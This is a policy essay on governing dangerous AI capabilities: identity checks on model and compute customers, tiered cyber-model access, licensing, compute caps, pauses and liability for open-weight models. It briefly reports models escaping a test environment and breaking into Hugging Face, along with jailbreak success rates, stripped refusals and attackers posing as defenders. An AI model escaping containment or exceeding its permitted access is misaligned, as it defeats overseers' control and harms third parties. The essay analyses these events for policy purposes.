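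Even a well-organised market may not cover the largest shared risk, a failure at a major model provider. Three companies' models support more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers survive by covering risks that don't all go wrong together, and Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses from such a failure for now. A travel agency could then insure its AI agent and still have no cover if the underlying model failed, even though the agency cannot inspect or repair that model.

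## Identity checks for access to hosted models

Insurers often can't tell how carefully their customers behave. A company that hosts a model can monitor its customers more easily because every request passes through its servers. It can also refuse a request or close an account before any harm occurs. Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) rules want the law to require hosts to use these abilities.

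The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* similarly argues for governing AI where people use it, through APIs, identity systems and monitoring tools. It predicts that this work will resemble fraud prevention more than nuclear nonproliferation. The article also supports the spread of open-source models for defence, which conflicts somewhat with identity checks because people can avoid the checks by using any strong model they can download.

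### What a provider would have to do

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, which opposes broad KYC rules, gives the example of two users who ask a model to map the services a network exposes to the internet. One is testing a rural hospital system's defences on its behalf, and the other belongs to a ransomware crew. Their prompts are identical, so the provider can tell the users apart only by knowing more about them.

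*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a provider could vet customers for a model with both helpful and harmful abilities. The provider would first decide which uses justify access, then check each applicant's identity and trustworthiness. American banks must already form a "reasonable belief" that they know every customer's true identity, for instance from a government ID. After approving someone, the provider would watch for unusual activity and penalise customers who evade the monitoring or lend their accounts to unauthorised people.

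The checks could vary with the risk. A student who wants comments on an essay might need only an email address, while the hospital's tester might have to show a company registration and the hospital's written permission. The law would probably also require providers to keep records for a set period and report suspicious customers to an authority. Without those reports, a customer suspended by one provider can apply to another.

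Cato objects that criminals will lie and pass as honest applicants. This is a serious problem if the provider only asks questions, but less so if it checks the answers, for example by calling the hospital an applicant names.

### Checks on rented computing power

An older set of proposals would apply KYC rules to companies that rent out computing power. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that a business renting advanced AI chips should supply proof of incorporation, a list of directors and a tax number. The cloud company would then monitor the customer's general pattern of use, such as whether it seemed to be training a model or only running one. A customer that couldn't explain where its money came from might lose access.

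Identity checks on customers who rent computing power mainly help a government find out who is building powerful models, so they support capability limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using them to let only approved customers rent enough for frontier training, and perhaps to enforce a pause. Checks on access to hosted models concern what people do with a finished model.

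Rented computing power is in one respect easier to police than a popular chatbot, which has far too many users for its provider to investigate each one closely. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that few cloud customers need enough hardware for frontier work, so a cloud company could investigate each of them. The company already has their names, billing addresses and card details.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists audits, civil and criminal penalties, and a duty to report foreign transactions that could help train large models for malicious hacking. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to check their customers.

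President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version seems to have followed. The rule would not have covered a hacker who paid for a hosted model, because he is the model company's customer, not the cloud company's. But it could have covered a foreigner who rented chips to run a downloaded model without the model company's knowledge.

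### OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI already checks some of its customers voluntarily. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the company's model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced hacking help for customers vetted through its Daybreak programme.

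The access rules below come from the Daybreak help page that OpenAI keeps up to date. The percentages come from the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which measured how often OpenAI's models carried out advanced hacking requests, such as chaining several flaws or bypassing a login.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Ordinary customers | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations |
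| Typical work | Code review, patching | Malware analysis, responding to attacks | Authorised break-ins, writing working exploits |
| Astra's behaviour | Usual refusals | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Advanced requests completed, August 2026 | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

For the most dangerous work, the main barrier is between Blue and Red. Blue switches off the filters that screen requests, but the model's training still makes it refuse nearly all advanced requests. Red customers get a separate model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI designed this test itself. The test covers only advanced requests, so the 2% figure doesn't mean Blue is useless for everyday defence.

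An individual who wants Blue must be an adult, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, which makes the account harder to steal. OpenAI also considers the intended work and may reject applicants who meet these requirements. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access.

A separate programme for security companies complicates the ban on resale. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes these partners building the models into their own products and services. OpenAI can vet each company but may have to rely on it to vet its customers.

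OpenAI also has a commercial interest in approving applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. But it has good reasons to be careful, since a customer's attack on a power grid would badly damage its reputation. Still, a legal duty with outside audits would give the public more assurance than a voluntary programme whose owner sets the criteria.

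### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic sells the same model with two levels of safeguards, a practice it began when it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's September system card (2026) describes their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same terms. Fable has extra safeguards against certain risky tasks in biology and hacking, whereas Mythos is more permissive and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply through a separate verification programme.

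The public version still contains the restricted abilities, so someone who gets past Fable's safeguards can use some of what Anthropic reserves for vetted customers without passing any check. Astra has the same weakness. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one attempt in twelve still worked.

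Identity therefore matters for ordinary accounts as well. An attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed eventually unless the provider notices him and closes his account. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, but if a new account requires only a new email address, a banned user can soon return. But a check strong enough to stop him would also burden every other customer.

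### The nearest bills in Congress

No American law appears to require model providers to vet customers according to risk. The closest bill is the GUARD Act, which would make chatbot companies verify their users' ages. Senator Chuck Grassley reported an amended version to the Senate on 11 May 2026 (US Congress, 2026).

An age check would do little to prevent attacks, because a 40-year-old ransomware criminal would pass it. A 17-year-old who reports security flaws responsibly might also lose access. But the bill would affect many more people than Daybreak does. Jibran Ludwig of the campaign group Fight for the Future calls it "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted in Biometric Update, warns that companies might have to check the age of people using search engines that include AI.

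PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes another bill, proposed in June 2026, that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill would not require anyone to find out who was using the models.

### What the checks catch

AI companies publish some information about misuse, but little of it concerns identity checks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts at misuse, including by malicious hackers and by groups that want to copy its models. More people may be trying, or OpenAI may have become better at noticing them. Either way, the increase doesn't show how many attackers gave up when a provider asked who they were.

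Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group had claimed to be doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic detected the activity through monitoring, investigated and closed the accounts, but too late for some of the victims. Checking the claim about the security firm might have stopped the group sooner, but a government could probably set up a company convincing enough to pass the check.

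Banks have used KYC for much longer, and supporters of AI checks often cite them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls checks on computing power "a natural extension of its success in finance". Figures from Cato cast doubt on that success. In a single year, American banks' reporting duties cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports, which led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). That is about 100,000 reports and more than $200 million for each investigation.

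Those figures understate the benefit. Other agencies also investigate financial crime, and nobody can count the criminals whom the rules deterred. The number of reports is high partly because banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, even by longtime customers. In 1994 Congress ordered the Treasury to reduce the number of reports by at least 30%, and in 2001 it found that their volume was again interfering with law enforcement. Cato's evidence is therefore a good argument against making AI companies report every borderline customer. It is much less relevant to Daybreak Red, where the check determines who gets the model and doesn't require an official to read a report.

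Banking shows that companies can carry out identity checks badly. Halkina's *Know your customer without asking too much* (2026) notes that Britain's financial regulator fined the bank Monzo £21.1 million in 2025. Some people had opened accounts by giving Buckingham Palace as their home address. An AI company could make similar mistakes if it approved customers quickly and in large numbers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that the program's planned April 2026 expansion would cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Staff could plausibly review that many applications one by one, but they couldn't review every ChatGPT user.

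Determined customers also find ways around the rules. Bank customers split large deposits into smaller ones, and Cato expects people to spread suspicious AI work across accounts and providers, or to move it to models on their own hardware. Providers could catch more of this by sharing information about suspended customers, but that would involve sharing personal data and might spread one provider's mistakes to others.

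### Privacy and exclusion

Cato's most convincing privacy objection is that the records could be dangerous if stolen. Security companies would have to tell a provider which systems they were testing, and their requests could reveal unfixed flaws, so records on thousands of these customers would give a thief a list of targets. Banks must keep the records they collect for five years, and Cato fears that regulators would want a similar rule for AI companies. It also expects some researchers and journalists to stop asking how attacks work, or to switch to foreign or downloaded models that no American company can monitor.

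A well-drafted rule could reduce these risks by letting a provider record that it had verified someone without keeping a copy of their passport, and by requiring the provider to delete most logs after a few months. However, an investigator may discover an attack only a year later, after most of the logs are gone. Cato itself accepts identity checks for a small group of partners with early access to the most capable systems, which is close to what Daybreak Red and Mythos do, so the serious disagreement is about ordinary users.

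Exclusion is a problem even for the small programmes. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to certain American organisations, although hospitals elsewhere run much of the same software. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red at all. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that frontier models were frequently refusing many defenders' requests. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

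That complaint is persuasive for anything that open-weight models can already do, since withholding an ability from defenders protects nobody once attackers can download a model that has it. OpenAI seems to be loosening its limits over time. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not from the newer GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November, it made the older GPT-5.6 Cyber available to all Red customers.

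### The months before an open model catches up

Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind in hacking. If that continues, a model as good as GPT-6 Cyber will be free to download between March and June 2027. Until then, identity checks can make it considerably harder for criminals to use a model that capable, and defenders can use it first.

OpenAI has begun to do so. CNA reports that OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. The Vanguard USA reports that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. A criminal group with the same model could have afforded to look for many of the same flaws.

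Finding a flaw protects people only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. The Vanguard USA says that the software's owners had fixed everything OpenAI reported, while CNA says only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. Fixes can also help attackers because they show where the flaw was. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 can already exploit Firefox fixes this way. A clinic that takes six months to update its computers will gain little from the delay.

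Slow approvals also waste part of the time before open models catch up. OpenAI said on 1 September that access to Astra for advanced security work would reach Blue customers after the first testers. More than two months later, after GPT-6 Cyber came out, its help page still limited Astra's reduced refusals to Red customers. If open models are six months behind, Blue customers had by then lost over a third of Astra's lead, although they could use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals in the meantime.

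Identity checks can keep criminals from using a hosted model's capabilities only until a comparable open-weight model appears. After that, the checks can still keep criminals away from the newest hosted models. A know-your-customer (KYC) law would therefore need a capability threshold that rises as open models improve. If Congress fixed the threshold at 2026 capabilities, providers might still be collecting passports in 2028 from people seeking help that they could get from a free open model.

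## The case for limiting who may build

Identity checks restrict access to a capability only until people can download an equally good model. Supporters of capability limits therefore want the law to apply earlier, before a developer trains the most dangerous models or at least before it publishes them. They argue that nobody can undo or compensate for some harms, so a rule that applies only after the harm comes too late. They also argue that the newest systems still need very large computing clusters, so governments would have only a few companies to watch.

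### Acting before the model exists

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry more about a developer publicly releasing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction than about a rival superpower stealing one. They argue that terrorists are far more likely than governments to make a biological weapon.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to stop the training itself. It thinks that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would most likely lead to catastrophe if built with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They don't want to wait for a model to prove dangerous, because researchers can't reliably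 predict when a dangerous ability will appear. And once such a model exists, inspectors have to watch everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another, which is much more intrusive.

The argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at everything. Most respondents put the chance lower, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has little reason to give up decades of progress. But a legislator can reject MIRI's estimate and still want somebody to check, before release, whether a model can help a terrorist make a virus.

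### Chips as the control point

Governments can count chips, unlike copies of a file. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them but depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to create a model and its scores on standard tests, so they expect that keeping chips from hostile groups would greatly limit what those groups could build.

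One proposal would require anyone selling advanced chips to have a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. If a data centre in Singapore bought 1,000 chips and secretly shipped half of them abroad, a visiting inspector would find 500 missing, and the owner could face a fine, prosecution or a ban on further purchases. The chips could also carry software that estimates their location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and disables them outside the permitted country.

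Hendrycks and colleagues aim their proposals at terrorists and small hostile states. They don't expect to stop all smuggling, and they think it is unrealistic to keep AI secrets from a superpower. Chip tracking doesn't fully stop even the smaller actors, because a group that can download a suitable model needs only enough chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. That is much narrower than a general ban on open-weight models, which Anthropic says it has never advocated, according to Willison (2026).

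Despite the uranium comparison, they are wary of licensing AI developers. They argue that good safety practice can change every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest instead presuming a developer partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause serious harm. Their nonproliferation plan therefore relies partly on liability, and campaigners can call for both.

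### How a licence would work

A licence makes a developer get permission before a particular step, such as starting a training run or releasing a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan place the rules for nuclear power at the strictest end of the range. Licensing modelled on those rules would involve a permit for each site, continuous inspection, and security clearances and formal training for staff.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something close to a licence on 30 November 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, under his proposal, developers would have to assess risks before each training run and again before using the model internally. Government agencies or licensed independent testers would examine the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and a regulator could forbid its release. Amodei also wants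 a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own frontier models this way. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sceptical blog post, says he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

The United States has already used a similar power without a licensing law. By late July 2026, Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the government acted with few rules and little transparency. A government can evidently stop a hosted model quickly and later allow it back into service.

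Licensing gives officials a lot of power, and large companies can best afford the lawyers it requires. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes pages about keeping AI under control and none about controlling the regulator. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help constrain the regulator. A high threshold would spare most start-ups from needing a licence.

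### How a compute cap would work

A compute cap forbids anyone from carrying out training runs above a fixed size. MIRI's proposed treaty, which the United States and China would lead, measures a run's size by its total number of operations.

| Size of the run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code, data and planned computation; inspectors must approve the run and can pause it |
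| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

MIRI's proposed treaty sets low limits on training compute because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited its training. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

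To enforce the cap, governments would move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored sites. They would search for hidden clusters using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. The 16-chip limit fits the other thresholds well. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 chips need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

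Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have major drawbacks. The world would forgo useful abilities, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. They say the political will for it doesn't exist yet, so they propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

### How a conditional pause would work

A conditional pause stops certain work until developers or researchers have met a stated condition. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, companies would agree not to cross common limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

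A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute cap, because a developer couldn't get around the limit by training more efficiently. But measuring perplexity requires access to the model, whereas an inspector can see a large data centre from outside. Some training may also make a model better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should start.

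The condition for restarting matters as much as the limit. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades. Anthropic has adopted a much milder delay. It has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. Smaller research runs continue, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied.

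Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

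A working paper from October 2026 proposes a hardware-based pause on training new AI models. For about ten years, factories would make only chips that run existing models and are practically useless for training new ones, as co-authors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Governments would still have to deal with the training chips already in use. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it doesn't disappear when those chips become a small share of the total.

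### The July 2026 letter

Employees of the leading laboratories have asked for help preparing such measures. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and Pachocki. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

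About 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed the letter by an early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories disagree with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Outside the laboratories, Nate Soares of MIRI complains that the letter's wording plays down the danger.

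The letter is good evidence that many people close to the technology want the option of slowing down. It is weaker evidence that slowing down would work, since the signatories say the necessary tools don't exist.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Licences and pauses both need a rule about whom they cover, and computing power is an increasingly poor test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which performed better because it spent longer on each question before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

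Legislators would also have to decide what counts as training. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run partway through. A law triggered directly by dangerous abilities would avoid these questions but give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company as a whole. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare this to banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Courts and regulators already have ways to deal with companies that might split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rules. The duties could range from publishing safety information to obtaining a nuclear-style licence.

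A spending test should hold up better than a compute threshold as algorithms improve, because it still covers a company that trains more efficiently on the same budget. But the test would miss a company that reproduced a dangerous capability for $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

### What cheaper training does to a limit

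Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, assuming someone trains it on 16 H100s in an unmonitored building.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
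| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |

About two months after the point shown in the last row, the run would no longer need approval under MIRI's original thresholds. The treaty would let officials lower the thresholds, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

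Licensing only the newest models avoids much of this problem, because the threshold can rise with the frontier. A long pause doesn't avoid it, because once the leaders stop, the frontier stays still and everyone behind them gets closer to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, catching up might take a couple of years. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that such controls are brittle is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against licensing.

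MIRI would also restrict research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues are reluctant but see no other way to make a halt last. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and could steal American companies' algorithms. If they are right, the six-month estimate may be too low.

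Recent evidence supports both sides. In early 2025, OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. But according to Holliday, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in the massive Stargate data centre in Texas. Efficiency gains have made older abilities cheaper, but the leading developers still need huge clusters.

Training spread over many sites would also weaken the cap, because each site could be too small for inspectors to notice. A developer would need about 230 H100s running at half speed to finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. They would fill 15 sites of up to 16 chips each and cost about $7 million in total. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 23,000 chips at more than 1,400 sites and cost over $700 million. The real numbers would be higher, because sending data between sites slows training.

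Sales records might miss a small purchase of chips but probably not a large one, so training over many sites would also undermine limits on older capabilities first, since these need fewer chips. A company that divided a run among a few huge data centres would still be easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would make hidden networks harder to build. MIRI would restrict research on distributed training, but its summary doesn't estimate how well such training works, so it is hard to say how soon distributed training could become a serious problem.

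### Using the delay

Toner thinks a delay is worth having if people use it to build defences. She suggests that governments help power and water companies prepare for AI attacks, and put the newest models into defensive software, before a dangerous ability spreads. For biological threats, she suggests working on a universal flu vaccine, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these as examples. Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly said after the Hugging Face attack that developers may have to slow down so that society has time "to harden", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

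Toner would lengthen the adaptation buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, as well as by delaying open releases. For example, governments can learn from trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons, and start preparing before the ability is widespread.

How much a licensing delay helps defenders depends partly on which model it holds back. If a licence delays a hosted model for 90 days while an open-weight developer keeps working, the open model may be released on the same day it would have been anyway. Defenders gain time only if they can use the hosted model during the wait, or if the open-weight developer needed its outputs for training. Delaying the release of the open model's weights by 90 days gives defenders 90 more days to prepare.

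Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be much cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. Toner concedes part of this. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still thinks preparing for a capability to spread is a better use of effort than trying to stop it from spreading forever.

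She has also found that many people who argue for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two and worry at least as much about AI escaping human control. She thinks they would be more convincing if they said so. But even a short delay can easily go to waste. The new American policy on DNA screening came 15 months late, so a six-month delay would have ended well before that one defence was ready.

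## Downloaded models, foreign developers and anonymous users

Once a delay has ended and anyone can download a model with the capability, a rule works only if it binds someone a court or regulator can still find. Who that is depends on how the person who caused the harm got the model.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to break into an American hospital's network and lock its records. In this invented example, the hospital loses $44 million on cancelled operations and new systems and owes another $6 million to patients who got worse while they waited, for a total of $50 million. The police don't know who did it.

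The attacker could have paid for access to a model hosted by an American developer, or subscribed to a network-testing tool that a start-up had built on such a model. He could have downloaded an American open-weight model and trained away its refusals. Or he could have downloaded an altered copy of a Chinese model, posted by an anonymous user who had removed its refusals.

| | Hosted model | Start-up's tool | American open weights | Altered Chinese weights |
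|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the hospital can identify | The developer, perhaps the account holder | The start-up, the developer, perhaps the subscriber | The developer | The original developer |
| Who can pay | The developer | The developer; the start-up only if insured | The developer, if it is large | The original developer, but mostly from assets in China |
| Which court has power | American | American | American | American courts perhaps, but Chinese courts over most of the assets |
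| Proof of the model's role | Good, if the logs survive | Good, from two sets of logs | Poor without the attacker's computer | Poor, and the alteration complicates it |
| Demands that still work | Identity checks, developer liability, licensing | Identity checks, deployer liability, compulsory insurance | Developer liability, licensing before release | Security rules for the hospital |

Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that companies that host models are often best placed to stop abuse, but his evidence suggests that they miss a lot of it. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The hospital might therefore learn which account the attacker used but not the attacker's name.

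The start-up is easy to sue but may own only $3 million, or 6% of the hospital's loss. The developer behind the tool might not have to pay the rest. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a model to adapt for diagnosing rare diseases. If the university adapts it carelessly and a patient suffers, he thinks the developer shouldn't pay unless it had reason to expect carelessness. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that supplied a reputable-looking start-up. Compulsory insurance for deployers would help the hospital most in this case.

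Identity checks on model customers don't cover either downloaded model. A licensing law could have stopped the American developer from publishing, but only if it had been in force before the release. Neither rule applies to the Chinese developer unless China adopts a similar one.

### Proving that a model was used

If the attacker used a hosted model, the hospital can ask a court to order the developer to hand over its logs. If he used a downloaded one, the only record may be on his own computer, and malicious code doesn't usually show which model wrote it. Even if the police seize the computer and find the model on it, the hospital still has to show that the attack would not have happened without that model. The developer can reply that the attacker would have downloaded a competitor's model instead. That reply becomes more convincing as capabilities spread, since more models of similar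 ability are available.

American judges sometimes make this kind of proof easier. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court said that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Judges tend to ease the proof most when the defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that strong evidence of carelessness could therefore get a case over a cyberattack to a jury even when it is unclear whether a model made the difference.

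Under strict liability, nobody has to prove carelessness, so the judge may hear no evidence of it and have less reason to be generous about causation. Ramakrishnan says judges might then dismiss more claims, though he admits he is speculating. A legislature could prevent this by writing a presumption of causation into the statute, but it would have to cover both whether the attacker used the defendant's model at all and whether the model's faults caused the damage.

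In the 1980s, some American courts let people harmed by the drug DES sue its manufacturers without proving which one had made the pills. Each manufacturer could owe damages in proportion to its share of the market. It would be hard to do the same for open-weight models, because they differ in ability and safeguards, while the pills were practically identical, and because nobody can count the copies that people pass on.

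Developers also have less incentive to be careful when a model's role in an attack is hard to prove. If victims can prove it in only one attack out of ten, a strictly liable developer would pay an average of $5 million for each attack that causes $50 million in harm. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation would make up the difference, but American courts award them only for malice or recklessness.

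### Publishing weights under American law

The ordinary duty to take reasonable care can include a duty not to make a crime easier, but courts limit that second duty. Ramakrishnan notes that a car dealer doesn't have to check whether a customer has a driving licence. By contrast, Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that someone who keeps anthrax must guard against a criminal stealing and using it. Courts are more likely to impose a duty when the crime is more foreseeable and severe.

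An ordinary open-weight chatbot is more like the car. A model that has taken over a simulated corporate network in its developer's own tests is closer to the anthrax, and a developer that published it anyway would have trouble claiming surprise. But pre-release tests don't always reveal what a model can do, because users often find better ways to draw out its abilities later.

The hospital would also have to name a reasonable precaution. The developer could have tested the model for longer, or delayed releasing the weights until software makers had fixed the flaws the model could find. Safeguards that survive retraining would be ideal, but Ramakrishnan says researchers haven't yet built them. If the only effective precaution was not to publish the weights, the court would have to decide whether publishing them was unreasonable.

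Product liability would probably help the hospital less. It applies to commercial sale or distribution, so it almost certainly doesn't cover a developer that publishes weights without a business motive, though it might cover one that gives a model away to increase demand for its other products. Courts have also been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable when another company builds it into a defective product, so a developer could argue that its model was sound until the attacker removed the refusals.

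Even a hospital that proves carelessness might not recover most of its losses. Negligence law allows claims for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and a court might treat much of the $44 million as purely financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty for models that do what would be a crime if a person did it. The wider duty could cover a model that carried out the break-in itself, but perhaps not one that only explained how to do it.

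### The European exemption for open-source software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives only individuals a right to compensation, so a hospital in Munich could not claim the $44 million. The patients could claim their $6 million if a defective product had caused their injuries. The hospital could claim that $6 million in their place if national law or a contract had transferred their rights to it.

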